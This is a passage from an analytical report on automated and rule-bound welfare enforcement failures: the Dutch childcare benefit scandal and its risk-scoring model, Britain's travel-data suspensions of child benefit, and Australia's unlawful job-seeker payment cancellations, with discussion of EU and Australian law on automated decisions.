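Parents who could not afford to repay a debt could ask for a personal payment plan. The tax administration then set monthly payments according to their means. After two years it stopped demanding payments towards any remaining debt, although it could still deduct money from their benefits and tax refunds for another three years.

The tax administration refused such a plan if it thought the debt was probably due to the parent's intent or gross negligence. A parent judged this way had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, whatever her income. For the parent in the example, this would be €500 a month. If she missed payments, the tax administration could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Debt counsellors could also refuse to help her.

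The label resembled a fraud finding, though gross negligence does not require a deliberate lie. Until mid-2016 the tax administration considered it for debts above €1,500, and after that only when the debt for a single year exceeded €10,000. A debt of €12,000 exceeds both thresholds but one of €92.31 is far below them, so the all-or-nothing rule exposed people to an accusation of serious wrongdoing over sums that would otherwise have been too small to consider.

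Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. The government later examined a random sample and found that 94 per cent of the decisions were unjustified by present-day standards. In those cases, officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents the grounds. Officials had therefore rarely justified the accusation, though this does not prove that all the parents in those cases were blameless.

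Parents often received the label because they had been late in reporting that their childcare had stopped. In many cases, no second official checked the decision. According to memos that Snel received in 2019, about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan had failed because of the label. An internal memo from February 2016 proposed applying the label automatically, without any check, to everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, so that 7,000 requests could be cleared quickly. The inquiry did not establish whether anyone had carried out the proposal.

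### What the debts did to families

Parents who had used De Appelbloesem wrote to Asscher about demands ranging from €8,000 to more than €30,000. Officials had warned Weekers in 2012 that the debts were similar in size to a normal annual salary. Jaap Uijlenbroek, who ran the tax administration from 2017 to 2020, acknowledged that the demands had pushed families into poverty and strained relationships. In his statement to the inquiry (*Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*, 2020), he added that parents and children had gone without any luxuries for long periods.

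The tax administration deducted old debts from parents' current childcare benefit, which could leave them unable to pay for the care they needed in order to work. In February 2018 the Ombudsman asked Snel to publicise a scheme under which parents could have these deductions reduced or stopped. Officials told Snel at the time that people with the label might spend many years on a subsistence income.

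Some parents also had children taken into care. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents who were living away from home under child protection measures at some point between 2015 and 2020. In 2022 the agency compared affected families with similar families and found no sign that the affair had made child protection measures more likely overall. Because it compared averages, debt may still have contributed to the removal of particular children, but nobody has established how often this happened.

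### Why the court upheld the rule until 2019

The highest administrative court first accepted the all-or-nothing rule for childcare benefit in 2011. Dutch administrative law normally forbids a decision from harming people out of proportion to its purpose. But the court held that this principle applied only where the law gave officials a choice, and that the benefit laws gave them none. It explained this reasoning most fully in June 2016, in the case of a parent who had shown that she paid part of her costs.

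Parents also relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property and requires a fair balance when the state takes it. In 2014 the court ruled that an advance was not the parent's property, because she could not assume she was entitled to it.

Bart Jan van Ettekoven, the court's president, later attributed its position to the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time. He admitted the court had stayed in a "strict groove" for too long. The legal scholar Besselink objected that blaming the law was unwise and incorrect, because neither its text nor its purpose required the all-or-nothing rule.

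The State Advocate's advice supports Besselink's view, as does the court's own change of mind. Although Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions, the court ruled on 23 October 2019 that the department could base the benefit on the costs a parent had paid, and that it had to consider whether a demand for repayment was proportionate. In the second of that day's two judgments, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) reproduce with a commentary, the judges explained that the many cases they had heard over the years had shown them how serious the financial consequences were.

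The department had defended the old rule as a deterrent, arguing that parents who risked losing only the excess might overstate their costs and hope that nobody checked. The judges accepted that prevention mattered but did not think it justified taking away the whole benefit. Marseille approved of the outcome but thought the court should have admitted that it had misread the Childcare Act, instead of presenting the change as a response to new circumstances. He had more sympathy for its earlier reading of Section 26, which he considered strict.

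It is uncertain whether the department could have relaxed the rule by itself. Marseille believed the court would have approved a milder rule if the department had adopted one early on. Another law professor, Zijlstra, who analysed the judgments for the inquiry, thought this conceivable but unlikely. By the time Weekers and Wiebes questioned the rule, officials were citing the court's approval as a reason to keep it, although the department had sought that approval in court. Australian officials had used the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt in a similar way.

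The Council of State (Raad van State) published a review of its own conduct, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken*, in November 2021. The court concluded that it should have abandoned the all-or-nothing rule earlier, and apologised to parents for failing to protect them. It still considered full repayment appropriate when a parent could not account for any of the money. Its mistake was to treat parents with small gaps in their evidence the same way. The uniform rule had made the law predictable and ensured that courts treated everyone alike, but it prevented a fair result in individual cases.

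The review also showed that the court could have examined childcare benefit decisions more critically, as it had done from about 2015 with government decisions in other fields, including gas extraction, housing fines and the closure of people's homes. The court now recommended that judges look harder at the information agencies give them, help the weaker party by investigating the facts, and make room for disagreement among themselves.

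The government ended the all-or-nothing rule with a decree, the *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen*, published in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, on 24 December 2019. The decree applied from the date of the October judgments.

### What parliament found

The 2020 inquiry examined what ministers and senior officials had known. The committee heard witnesses under oath in November and reported on 17 December that the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax administration for treating parents as a group and branding them as fraudsters. It also blamed parliament and the cabinet for passing such rigid laws, and the courts for setting aside principles that should have protected people.

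The committee listed several moments at which ministers or senior officials could have acted on what they knew, though it did not think that ministers had known everything. Weekers and Wiebes testified that they were unaware of how the department treated groups of parents or assigned the label. One ministry was responsible for policy and another for carrying it out, so Asscher could refer complaints about repayments to the finance ministry, while the tax administration maintained that the law had to change first. Asscher told the committee that he should have asked more questions when he learned how much De Appelbloesem parents owed.

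The department also had a financial reason to continue. From 2014 it received €25 million a year for extra checks, on condition that it recovered the same amount in benefits that people should not have received. In late 2018 it moved staff from objections to checks to meet this target. When Agaath Cleyndert took over as director that December, she had to decide on her second day whether to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

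A second inquiry looked at fraud policy across the benefits and social security systems. The House of Representatives' report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), concluded that all three branches of government had failed. Parliament and the cabinet had made bad laws, the agencies had acted unlawfully, and the courts had not protected people. The committee found that the state had stopped distinguishing mistakes from fraud, and that financial targets had encouraged agencies to look for fraud where there was none.

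It was also more critical of parliament than the first committee, which had not been asked to investigate the House's own role. Members of parliament had demanded a tough approach to fraud, often in response to news reports, and then failed to fix the laws they had passed. The committee warned that "it could happen again tomorrow" because the underlying causes remained. It recommended abolishing the system of benefits, giving citizens a right to personal contact with the government, and moving the highest administrative court out of the Council of State and into the ordinary judiciary.

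## The Netherlands: what the risk-scoring algorithm did

The all-or-nothing rule determined how much a parent could lose once an official found a fault in her application. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits department's risk classification model helped choose which applications officials examined. It covered childcare and housing benefits and was used to find errors of any kind, not only fraud.

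### From application to risk score

The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) described the model in a series of letters to parliament, each titled *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*. According to its letter of November 2021, staff built the model in 2013 from applications that officials had checked by hand and judged correct or incorrect. The software looked for characteristics, called indicators, that were more common in one group than the other. For example, if incorrect applications often involved a long distance between home and childcare, a distance above some threshold raised the score, while other values lowered it.

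Officials called the model self-learning because staff kept retraining it with new examples, some from checks the model had prompted and others from applications picked at random. Retraining changed the weight of each indicator, and staff dropped indicators that no longer predicted anything.

Every month, before paying out benefits, the department ran its draft decisions through the model, which gave each one a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Officials then received the highest-scoring applications, except those in which nothing had changed, those they had recently checked and those already under review after an objection.

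It is not entirely clear how far down the ranking officials checked. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020) reports two accounts given to the Dutch Data Protection Authority. In one, officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores. In the other, they checked almost everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. The ministry said the number depended on how many staff were free. Officials checked about 26,000 childcare applications this way between 2014 and 2019, or more than 350 a month, so they must often have received well over 100.

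The official who opened a file saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection, but may have known that the file was considered high risk, because the department's system registered these jobs under that heading. The official compared the application with the legal conditions and usually asked the parent for evidence. New applicants received nothing during the check, sometimes for several months, while existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. The ministry admitted that officials had wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents or the department failed to record them properly.

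Hiding the score prevented it from influencing the official's judgement, but also prevented the official from telling a parent why the department had picked her, or warning the data specialists that a particular indicator kept producing false alarms.

### Citizenship, income and debt

The department used about 40 indicators for childcare benefit at one time or another, according to *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, an official list covering 2014 to 2019. They included the parent's age and income, whether she had a partner, the hours of childcare she claimed, how late she had applied and whether she had stopped paying for health insurance. Another was whether she was a Dutch citizen. Parents with only a foreign nationality got a higher risk score, whatever that nationality was, but someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality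 counted as Dutch.

Staff had included citizenship partly because of the Bulgarian fraud case of 2013, and partly because they found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The deputy National Ombudsman questioned the indicator that same year. After hearing the department's explanation, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

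An official study, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), compared the childcare applicants whom officials checked with everyone who received the benefit.

| Average, 2015–2019 | Applicants checked after selection | All recipients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dutch citizens | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Living with a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
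| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

On these figures, the model selected people without Dutch citizenship at roughly six times the rate of Dutch citizens. The study could not determine how much of this difference was due to the citizenship indicator, because the indicators interacted and their weights kept changing. Lacking Dutch citizenship was not enough by itself to put a person at the top of the ranking.

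Staff removed the citizenship indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, after it had lost its predictive value. Yet in one month of 2019, people without Dutch citizenship submitted 21 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring applications, compared with 4.5 per cent of the rest. This suggests that the other indicators could produce much the same imbalance without it.

For part of the period, the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, a fairly direct substitute for citizenship. Residents receive this number at birth or when they register in the Netherlands. According to the department's own privacy assessment, the purpose was to find out how long someone had been in the country. The median age of the number was 2 years among the childcare applicants selected and 28 years among all recipients. The ministry first drew attention to this indicator in its letter of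 April 2022, in which it acknowledged the link with nationality.

The ministry told Dutch journalists that, from March 2016 at the latest, low income raised the risk score and higher income lowered it, Linda.nl reported. In partial defence, the ministry said that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. But these parents also lost the most under the all-or-nothing rule, so the model concentrated checks on the people a check could hurt most.

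Some indicators reflected the department's own earlier decisions about the parent. Throughout the period, the model used unpaid benefit debts, and for a time it also used whether the department had previously set the parent's childcare benefit to zero. A debt the department had wrongly imposed could therefore make another check more likely.

### The Data Protection Authority and Amnesty International

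The authority began its investigation after a tip in April 2017 that the department was recording the second nationality of Dutch applicants. That July the tax administration replied that it had no such data and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department conceded that the reply had been partly wrong and incomplete.

In July 2020 the authority concluded that the department had broken privacy law in three ways. It had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which made no difference to their entitlement. It had used citizenship as an indicator in the model. It had also used nationality to look for organised fraud, for instance by ordering monthly counts of applicants from each country. The authority also considered the last two practices discriminatory.

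The authority objected to the indicator partly on practical grounds. A foreign parent's entitlement depends on whether she lives in the Netherlands lawfully. A Swedish woman registered with a Dutch municipality meets that condition just as a Dutch citizen does, but the indicator treated her like someone with no right to live there. If the department had combined nationality with registration or a residence permit, it would have had a more accurate indicator that affected fewer people.

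The authority did not apply the stricter European rules for fully automated decisions because an official examined every selected file. In December 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the department's use of nationality data, according to Computable.

Amnesty International had published *Xenophobic Machines* that October. The report called the scandal a violation of human rights and argued that using nationality as a risk factor amounted to racial profiling. In its subtitle, it blamed the "unregulated use of algorithms". The next day Renske Leijten, a member of parliament, asked the government to publish the model. The ministry said it could not hand over the software itself, but in November it released more than 70 documents about the model.

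### The separate fraud blacklist

The tax administration also kept a register of suspected fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which is sometimes confused with the model. The model recalculated a score for each application every month, whereas FSV held entries about named people that staff made by hand after receiving a tip or becoming suspicious themselves.

About half the people whom the benefits department entered in FSV also went on a "supervision list". For a long time afterwards, officials examined every application these people made and every change they reported. In its letter of December 2021, the ministry could not explain why staff had put some people on this list and not others.

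FSV and the model were not automatically linked, but information passed between them. In 2013 staff trained the model partly on cases from FSV's predecessor, and later they added the results of checks on people on the supervision list. Suspicions that began with a tip could therefore affect the scores of strangers with similar characteristics. In the other direction, about 2 per cent of the applications the model selected were followed by an FSV entry. The consultancy PwC, which reported this in *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), could not tell whether the check had led to the entry.

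The tax administration switched FSV off in February 2020 because it broke privacy law. In April 2022 the Data Protection Authority imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over the register.

### How a ranking can confirm itself

Retraining a model on the results of checking the files it selected can preserve an error in the model indefinitely. Suppose there are two large groups of applicants, A and B, and 20 per cent of applications in each contain mistakes. Before the model exists, officials examine 100 files from each group and find mistakes in 10 files from A and 30 from B, either by chance or because they picked the more suspicious files from B.

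The model estimates each group's risk from these files and ranks B above A. Officials can check 100 files a month, so they take all 100 from B. Each month they find 20 mistakes and add the results to the training data.

| | Files examined from A | Estimated risk for A | Files examined from B | Estimated risk for B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 100 | 10% | 100 | 30% |
| After 1 month | 100 | 10% | 200 | 25% |
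| After 4 months | 100 | 10% | 500 | 22% |
| After 9 months | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 21% |

The estimate for B gradually approaches the true rate of 20 per cent. But officials examine no more files from A, so its estimate stays at 10 per cent and B remains permanently at the top of the ranking. After nine months, B accounts for 210 of the 220 mistakes on record, which looks like strong evidence against that group. If officials had instead examined 50 files a month from each group, the estimates would have been about 18 per cent for A and 22 per cent for B.

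The loop is worse if the checks are unfair. If officials also count an application as wrong whenever a parent cannot find an old document, they might record 35 mistakes per 100 files. The estimate for B would then rise from 30 to 34.5 per cent over the nine months. Group A would look just as bad under the same checks, but officials never check its files.

The Dutch model had some protection against this because staff also trained it on randomly selected applications, though it is unclear how many. The citizenship indicator behaved rather like group B in the table. The ministry reported that the indicator's influence shrank as the model received more examples of correct applications from people who were not Dutch citizens. But officials applied the all-or-nothing rule when they labelled applications "incorrect", so those examples could include applications with only minor omissions. The surviving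 records are too poor to measure the overall effect. No training before March 2016 is documented, and the department can no longer retrieve the indicator scores for 2014.

### How many wrongly accused parents the model selected

No exact number exists. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024), a study by the benefits department, which was by then a separate agency, gives the closest estimate. The model had selected just over 80,000 people for a check on either benefit, and by January 2024 the body that compensates victims of the scandal had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims.

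Even if all 5,500 were among the roughly 26,000 wrongly accused parents, the model would have selected only about a fifth of that group. (The model also selected about 26,000 childcare applications, but the matching number is a coincidence.) It selected some of the 5,500 only because of their housing benefit. Others may have been harmed by a different decision, perhaps in a different year.

The agency's study contains evidence that this was common. Staff examined 1,200 childcare files, half selected by the model and half by a simple rule that picked out very large benefits, usually above €20,000 a year. Excluding files chosen because the parents were recognised victims, 146 of the 500 people selected by the model were recognised victims, as were 145 of the 500 selected by the rule. Among the 200 people in the model's group whose benefit had stayed the same or gone up after the check, 58 were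 recognised victims, so that check can hardly have ruined them.

The sample contained equal numbers of files with each outcome, so these shares do not apply to everyone the model selected. The two groups were also not fully independent. The ministry disclosed in its January 2024 letter that the department had also used the model's scores to choose among the large benefits from March to November 2019.

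### The dispute over the algorithm's share of the blame

The all-or-nothing rule was already four years old, and the courts had approved it, when the department began using the model. The rule also predated an earlier scoring system, HR60, which the department introduced in late 2012 to clear a backlog of final childcare settlements. HR60 scored cases using fixed rules that staff had written. It processed low-scoring cases automatically and sent high-scoring ones to officials.

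The model also had little to do with the group investigations. The ministry first denied that CAF, the team behind the Dadim case, had used the scores, then corrected itself in April 2022. PwC found that staff had looked at the scores of more than 9,000 people when assessing tips about organised fraud, but that the scores had influenced the decision to open an investigation in only three CAF cases, involving 139 people. CAF cases as a whole affected thousands of parents. PwC could not rule out further use, because staff had shared scores informally without keeping records.

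Most of the labels of intent or gross negligence also did not result from the model's selections. Staff applied the label after 3,085 of the childcare selections and 612 of the housing benefit selections. Even if all of these labels resulted from the model's selection, they would account for at most about 15 per cent of the 25,000 to 35,000 people who received one.

Once the model had selected a file, officials seem to have treated the parent no more harshly than in other checks. They telephoned slightly more often, and when a parent had not fully answered their questions, they sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases, compared with 14 of 197 in the other checks. Both figures are very low, since the law required a reminder before the department could stop a benefit. The comparison could not reveal faults common to both sets of checks, and the study did not examine whether the selections or the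 decisions were right.

Equal treatment after selection also does not rebut the charge of discrimination. If every check carries the same risk of a ruinous demand, a group that officials check six times as often will face six times as many of these demands per head. Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the cases the model selected. PwC counted these early cuts as sparing people later repayments. Some surely did, but under the all-or-nothing rule others took money from parents who were entitled to most of it.

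The model also harmed people who had done nothing wrong by delaying their payments and leading officials to mark some of them for repeated checks. In the sample, officials gave this mark to 233 of the 600 childcare applicants selected by the model and 186 of the 600 in the comparison group. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma, and criticised the department for not correcting it for bias.

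The evidence suggests the model played a limited role in the scandal as a whole. It made checks more likely for poor, single and foreign parents, but the rule and the way officials applied it caused most of the financial damage. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights made a similar distinction in October 2023 when ruling on complaints from three parents. It found the criteria used to select them for checks neutral and justified, a more lenient view than the Data Protection Authority had taken of the citizenship indicator. But it held that the department had indirectly discriminated against all three on grounds of race through its harsh corrections and repayment demands.

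## Later cases: British child benefit and Australian job-seeker payments

Between August and October 2025, the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for 23,794 families because travel records suggested that they had emigrated. It later cleared 14,156 of them. In August 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that two agencies had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 job seekers between 2022 and 2024. Both cases began after Robodebt had ended and the Dutch cabinet had resigned.

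### What the travel records showed

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to receive it, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday. It relies on parents to report a move abroad, and some do not.

In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using travel data to find these families. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes weaknesses in the data. The data came mainly from the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, so someone who cancelled at the last minute could appear to have left. Britain does not collect border-control data on departures, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems did not hold such data on arrivals. HMRC also used only flight records, so a person who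 flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed to be still abroad.

If a family flies from Belfast to Spain for a week, returns to Dublin and takes a bus home across the open land border, the records contain a departure but no return. After 12 weeks, the family appears to have emigrated. Families in Northern Ireland often use Dublin because flights there are cheaper, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. About 800 of the families whose payments HMRC stopped lived in Northern Ireland.

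Other families had not travelled at all. Sharna Vincent booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to her about the trip two years later, as reported in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*.

### The pilot and the check that HMRC dropped

The Digital Economy Act, which allowed HMRC and the Home Office to share the data, required a pilot. In 2024 HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks, and HMRC staff looked for reasons not to pursue some of them. The most useful check was of Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show the wages that British employers pay, because someone still working for a British employer had probably not emigrated.

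The PAYE check removed 527 families and other checks removed 79. HMRC immediately stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other child benefit enquiries, and took this as support for stopping payments at the start. But it had stopped payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them.

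Before the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the PAYE check to the end of the process because experienced staff were not yet available and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. HMRC also wrote a new form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The form had 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with five pages and 14 questions in the pilot. Staff agreed both changes at a workshop in May.

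The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, an accidental change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, HMRC stopped some payments because of apparent absences that had ended before the child was born.

### How many families lost payments wrongly

The National Audit Office compared the results of the pilot and the rollout as they stood in April 2026.

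| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Families investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments stopped, then family cleared | 1,411 | 14,156 |

Families cleared by the PAYE check never lost their payments in the pilot, but such families lost them in the rollout because HMRC ran the check only after the problems had emerged.

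The missing check explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had removed the 5,327 families at the start, it would still have stopped payments to 8,829 eligible families, or 48 per cent of those left. They lost money because HMRC suspended payments before asking any questions.

The figure of 14,156 may be too high or too low. HMRC eventually let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so it may have cleared some who did not live there. It also ended payments to people who failed to reply, some of whom may have been entitled. Of the 628 undecided cases, 507 involved families who had contested an initial finding that they were ineligible.

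Earlier press reports gave slightly different totals. Two articles in The Detail covered the suspensions: *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* (2025) quoted HMRC's first count of 23,489 affected families, and *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported around 13,700 wrongful suspensions.

### How the error came to light and how fast HMRC repaired it

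Until mid-September HMRC opened between 219 and 431 enquiries a week, but by the week of 20 October it was opening 5,240. Between mid-September and that week, calls from affected families rose from 132 to 2,798 a week. The Detail and the Guardian reported on the families in October, and MPs on the Treasury committee demanded answers. HMRC had less warning from its own statistics, because complaints about child benefit did not increase and it had no direct measure of how the enquiries affected people.

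At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening enquiries that began by suspending payments. It apologised, gave families four more weeks to reply and introduced a simplified PAYE check, which led it to restore 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. It had finished 76 per cent of the enquiries that ended in the family's favour by then, and 93 per cent by the end of December. About 1,000 eligible families therefore waited into the new year. HMRC could not calculate the average wait. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week and would miss about £360 over eight weeks.

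HMRC backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It estimated that the rollout had saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year.

The programme resumed in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. HMRC now checks PAYE records first, uses ferry and rail data, and excludes people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. Parents have at least a month to reply before HMRC stops any payments.

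### Why the British safeguards failed

The legally required pilot did not protect families because HMRC changed the process afterwards. A cross-government board reviewed the pilot's results and recommended a wider rollout, but its remit covered data sharing, not HMRC's treatment of claimants. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes. The board later said it would have expected to be told, and it now checks each year whether agencies have changed their procedures.

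No senior official at HMRC had overall responsibility for the programme. An internal audit in December 2025 found that staff had dropped the PAYE check without formally assessing the risks. HMRC had considered in advance what would happen to eligible families, but it predicted only a "small additional administrational burden". This prediction underestimated the loss of income and the difficulty of gathering bank statements, travel tickets, a school letter and a medical summary within a month.

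HMRC said it had not automated these decisions, because staff made each suspension. However, the procedure was to stop payments as soon as an enquiry opened, and staff no longer checked the PAYE records that might have shown a family was still in the country.

Publicity brought a response much faster than it had with Robodebt. HMRC halted the suspensions about six weeks after scaling up, while the Australian government kept averaging incomes for almost three years after the first wave of public criticism.

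### Australia's change from "must" to "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises Australian benefit recipients who miss required tasks, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and Services Australia makes the payments. Since 2018, people have received a demerit point when they miss a task without a valid reason. Someone with five demerits enters the "Penalty Zone", unless a review finds that they cannot meet the requirements. In that zone, people lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After a third, Services Australia cancels the benefit, and the person must wait four weeks and reapply.

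Until April 2022, a decision-maker who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse had to impose the penalty. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may" in section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. From then on, the decision-maker also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in that person's circumstances. To explain the change, the government gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

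The agencies changed neither their procedures nor their software to reflect the new wording, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). An officer at Services Australia still decided only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person had none, the officer recorded the failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. The officer had no opportunity to consider whether cancellation was appropriate.

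This happened to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Another 45 lost their payments automatically under a different section after DEWR's secretary had ordered a pause. Information Age reported the combined total of 1,009.

These cancellations differ from Robodebt's false debts because an officer had rejected each of the 964 people's excuses, and some would probably have lost their payments under a lawful process too. The number cannot be known because nobody considered their circumstances. The consequences were severe in any case, because JobSeeker Payment is below the poverty line even when paid in full.

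### Why nobody updated the system

DEWR believed the amendment simply described existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew the system cancelled payments automatically, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording required. DEWR told the Ombudsman that nobody had considered how the amendment would affect automated cancellations. Quality checks at both agencies missed the error.

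DEWR already had reason to be careful, because in April 2020 its technical staff had found another fault, which kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone too long.

The 2022 law also required the department's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias. DEWR drafted it but delayed it after the Robodebt royal commission to keep it consistent with the government's wider plans for automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have revised the rules later, and that some protection would have been much better than none.

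Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that DEWR took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. Carney, who ruled against Robodebt debts as a tribunal member, adds that the tribunal's successor did not detect the unlawful cancellations either. DEWR told the Ombudsman about them in late November 2024, more than four months after the pause.

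### What has happened to the framework since

In March 2025 DEWR paused more penalties because of other legal and operational failures, which had affected over 10,000 people, according to the welfare council ACOSS (2025). ACOSS also says that temporary payment suspensions under the framework affect nearly 240,000 people every three months.

The consultancy Deloitte finished a review of the software in June 2025. Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound. InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that the review also compared the framework with the systems of New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, none of which was highly automated. In December 2025, the Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, recommended closer oversight of the outside employment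 services that make many of the earlier decisions about job seekers.

That month DEWR promised that public servants would always be involved in decisions to impose penalties. On 26 October 2026 it resumed suspending payments for refusing work and cancelling them for failing to re-establish contact within four weeks. The 45 late cancellations had been for failing to re-establish contact. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) attacked the resumption. Penalties for persistent failures, the kind imposed on the 964, should return in the first quarter of 2027, according to People Matters.

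The Shepparton News reports that many recipients had to produce detailed old documents to recover their money. In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation, using its own records to identify those most likely to be eligible. It consulted the public on a draft of the Digital Protections Framework in September but had not put the rules into force by late October, more than four years after Parliament required them.

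### European limits on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. National law can permit such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. People are also entitled to know that an automated decision system is in use.

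The word "solely" limits this protection, which is why the Dutch Data Protection Authority did not apply the rule to the childcare risk model. Britain kept the rule when it left the EU, but HMRC's suspensions would probably fall outside it too if staff really decided each one.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, control data quality and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and must tell the people concerned that it is being used. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

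The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It would probably cover the Dutch risk model, but not income averaging or the automatic cancellations in Australia.

### Australia's response to the royal commission

In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the Australian government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, some only in principle. It rejected a further suggestion to end the blanket secrecy of cabinet documents, which had helped hide how Robodebt worked.

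The royal commission made two recommendations about automated decisions. It proposed a consistent legal framework under which agencies would explain their systems in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also proposed a body with the power to audit these systems.

Parliament has since replaced the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals. The new tribunal's president can refer recurring faults to ministers, departments and an advisory council. A department then has three months to report what it has done. A 2025 law requires officials to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

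The law on automated decisions has changed more slowly. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on it from November 2024 to January 2025, and in July 2026 the government promised again to develop a framework. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations that use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects to say so in their privacy policies. Carney points out that they will not have to explain how their systems work.

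### Carney's case against relying on prevention

Carney considers the new appeal rights a real improvement but too slow for systems that make decisions in bulk. He calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. He agrees that stopping bad systems before they start arguably deserves the most investment, but he doubts that the usual preventive measures would work for benefits because the government both proposes the system and controls the process meant to test it.

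He gives the example of "co-design", in which future users help to shape a system. A government that expects large savings will not publicise its plan before the budget, so it will consult people only to approve what ministers have already chosen. He thinks public hearings before an independent body, like those for planning permission, would probably give enough protection. No government has seriously considered them, partly because of the cost and delay.

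Carney also objects to rules that become stricter as the estimated risk rises. Services Australia's computers had misapplied the law on earnings that spanned two payment fortnights, causing at least 100,000 wrong payments. Officials might have classed the calculation as low-risk because each error could be small, yet the errors built up over years. Carney would base regulation on the harm that systems cause, and have a regulator with enforcement powers look for problems without waiting for complaints.

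The Digital Protections Framework supports his argument about enforcement, since Parliament ordered a preventive measure and DEWR left it unfinished for years. The British case supports him only in part. HMRC ran a pilot before it received money for the full programme, because the law required one, and the pilot's PAYE check spared 527 families. But HMRC could drop the check without anyone's permission. A rule requiring fresh approval for such changes would also be preventive, and if an outside body enforced it, it would not depend on the agency's goodwill.

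## How speed and scale multiplied the errors

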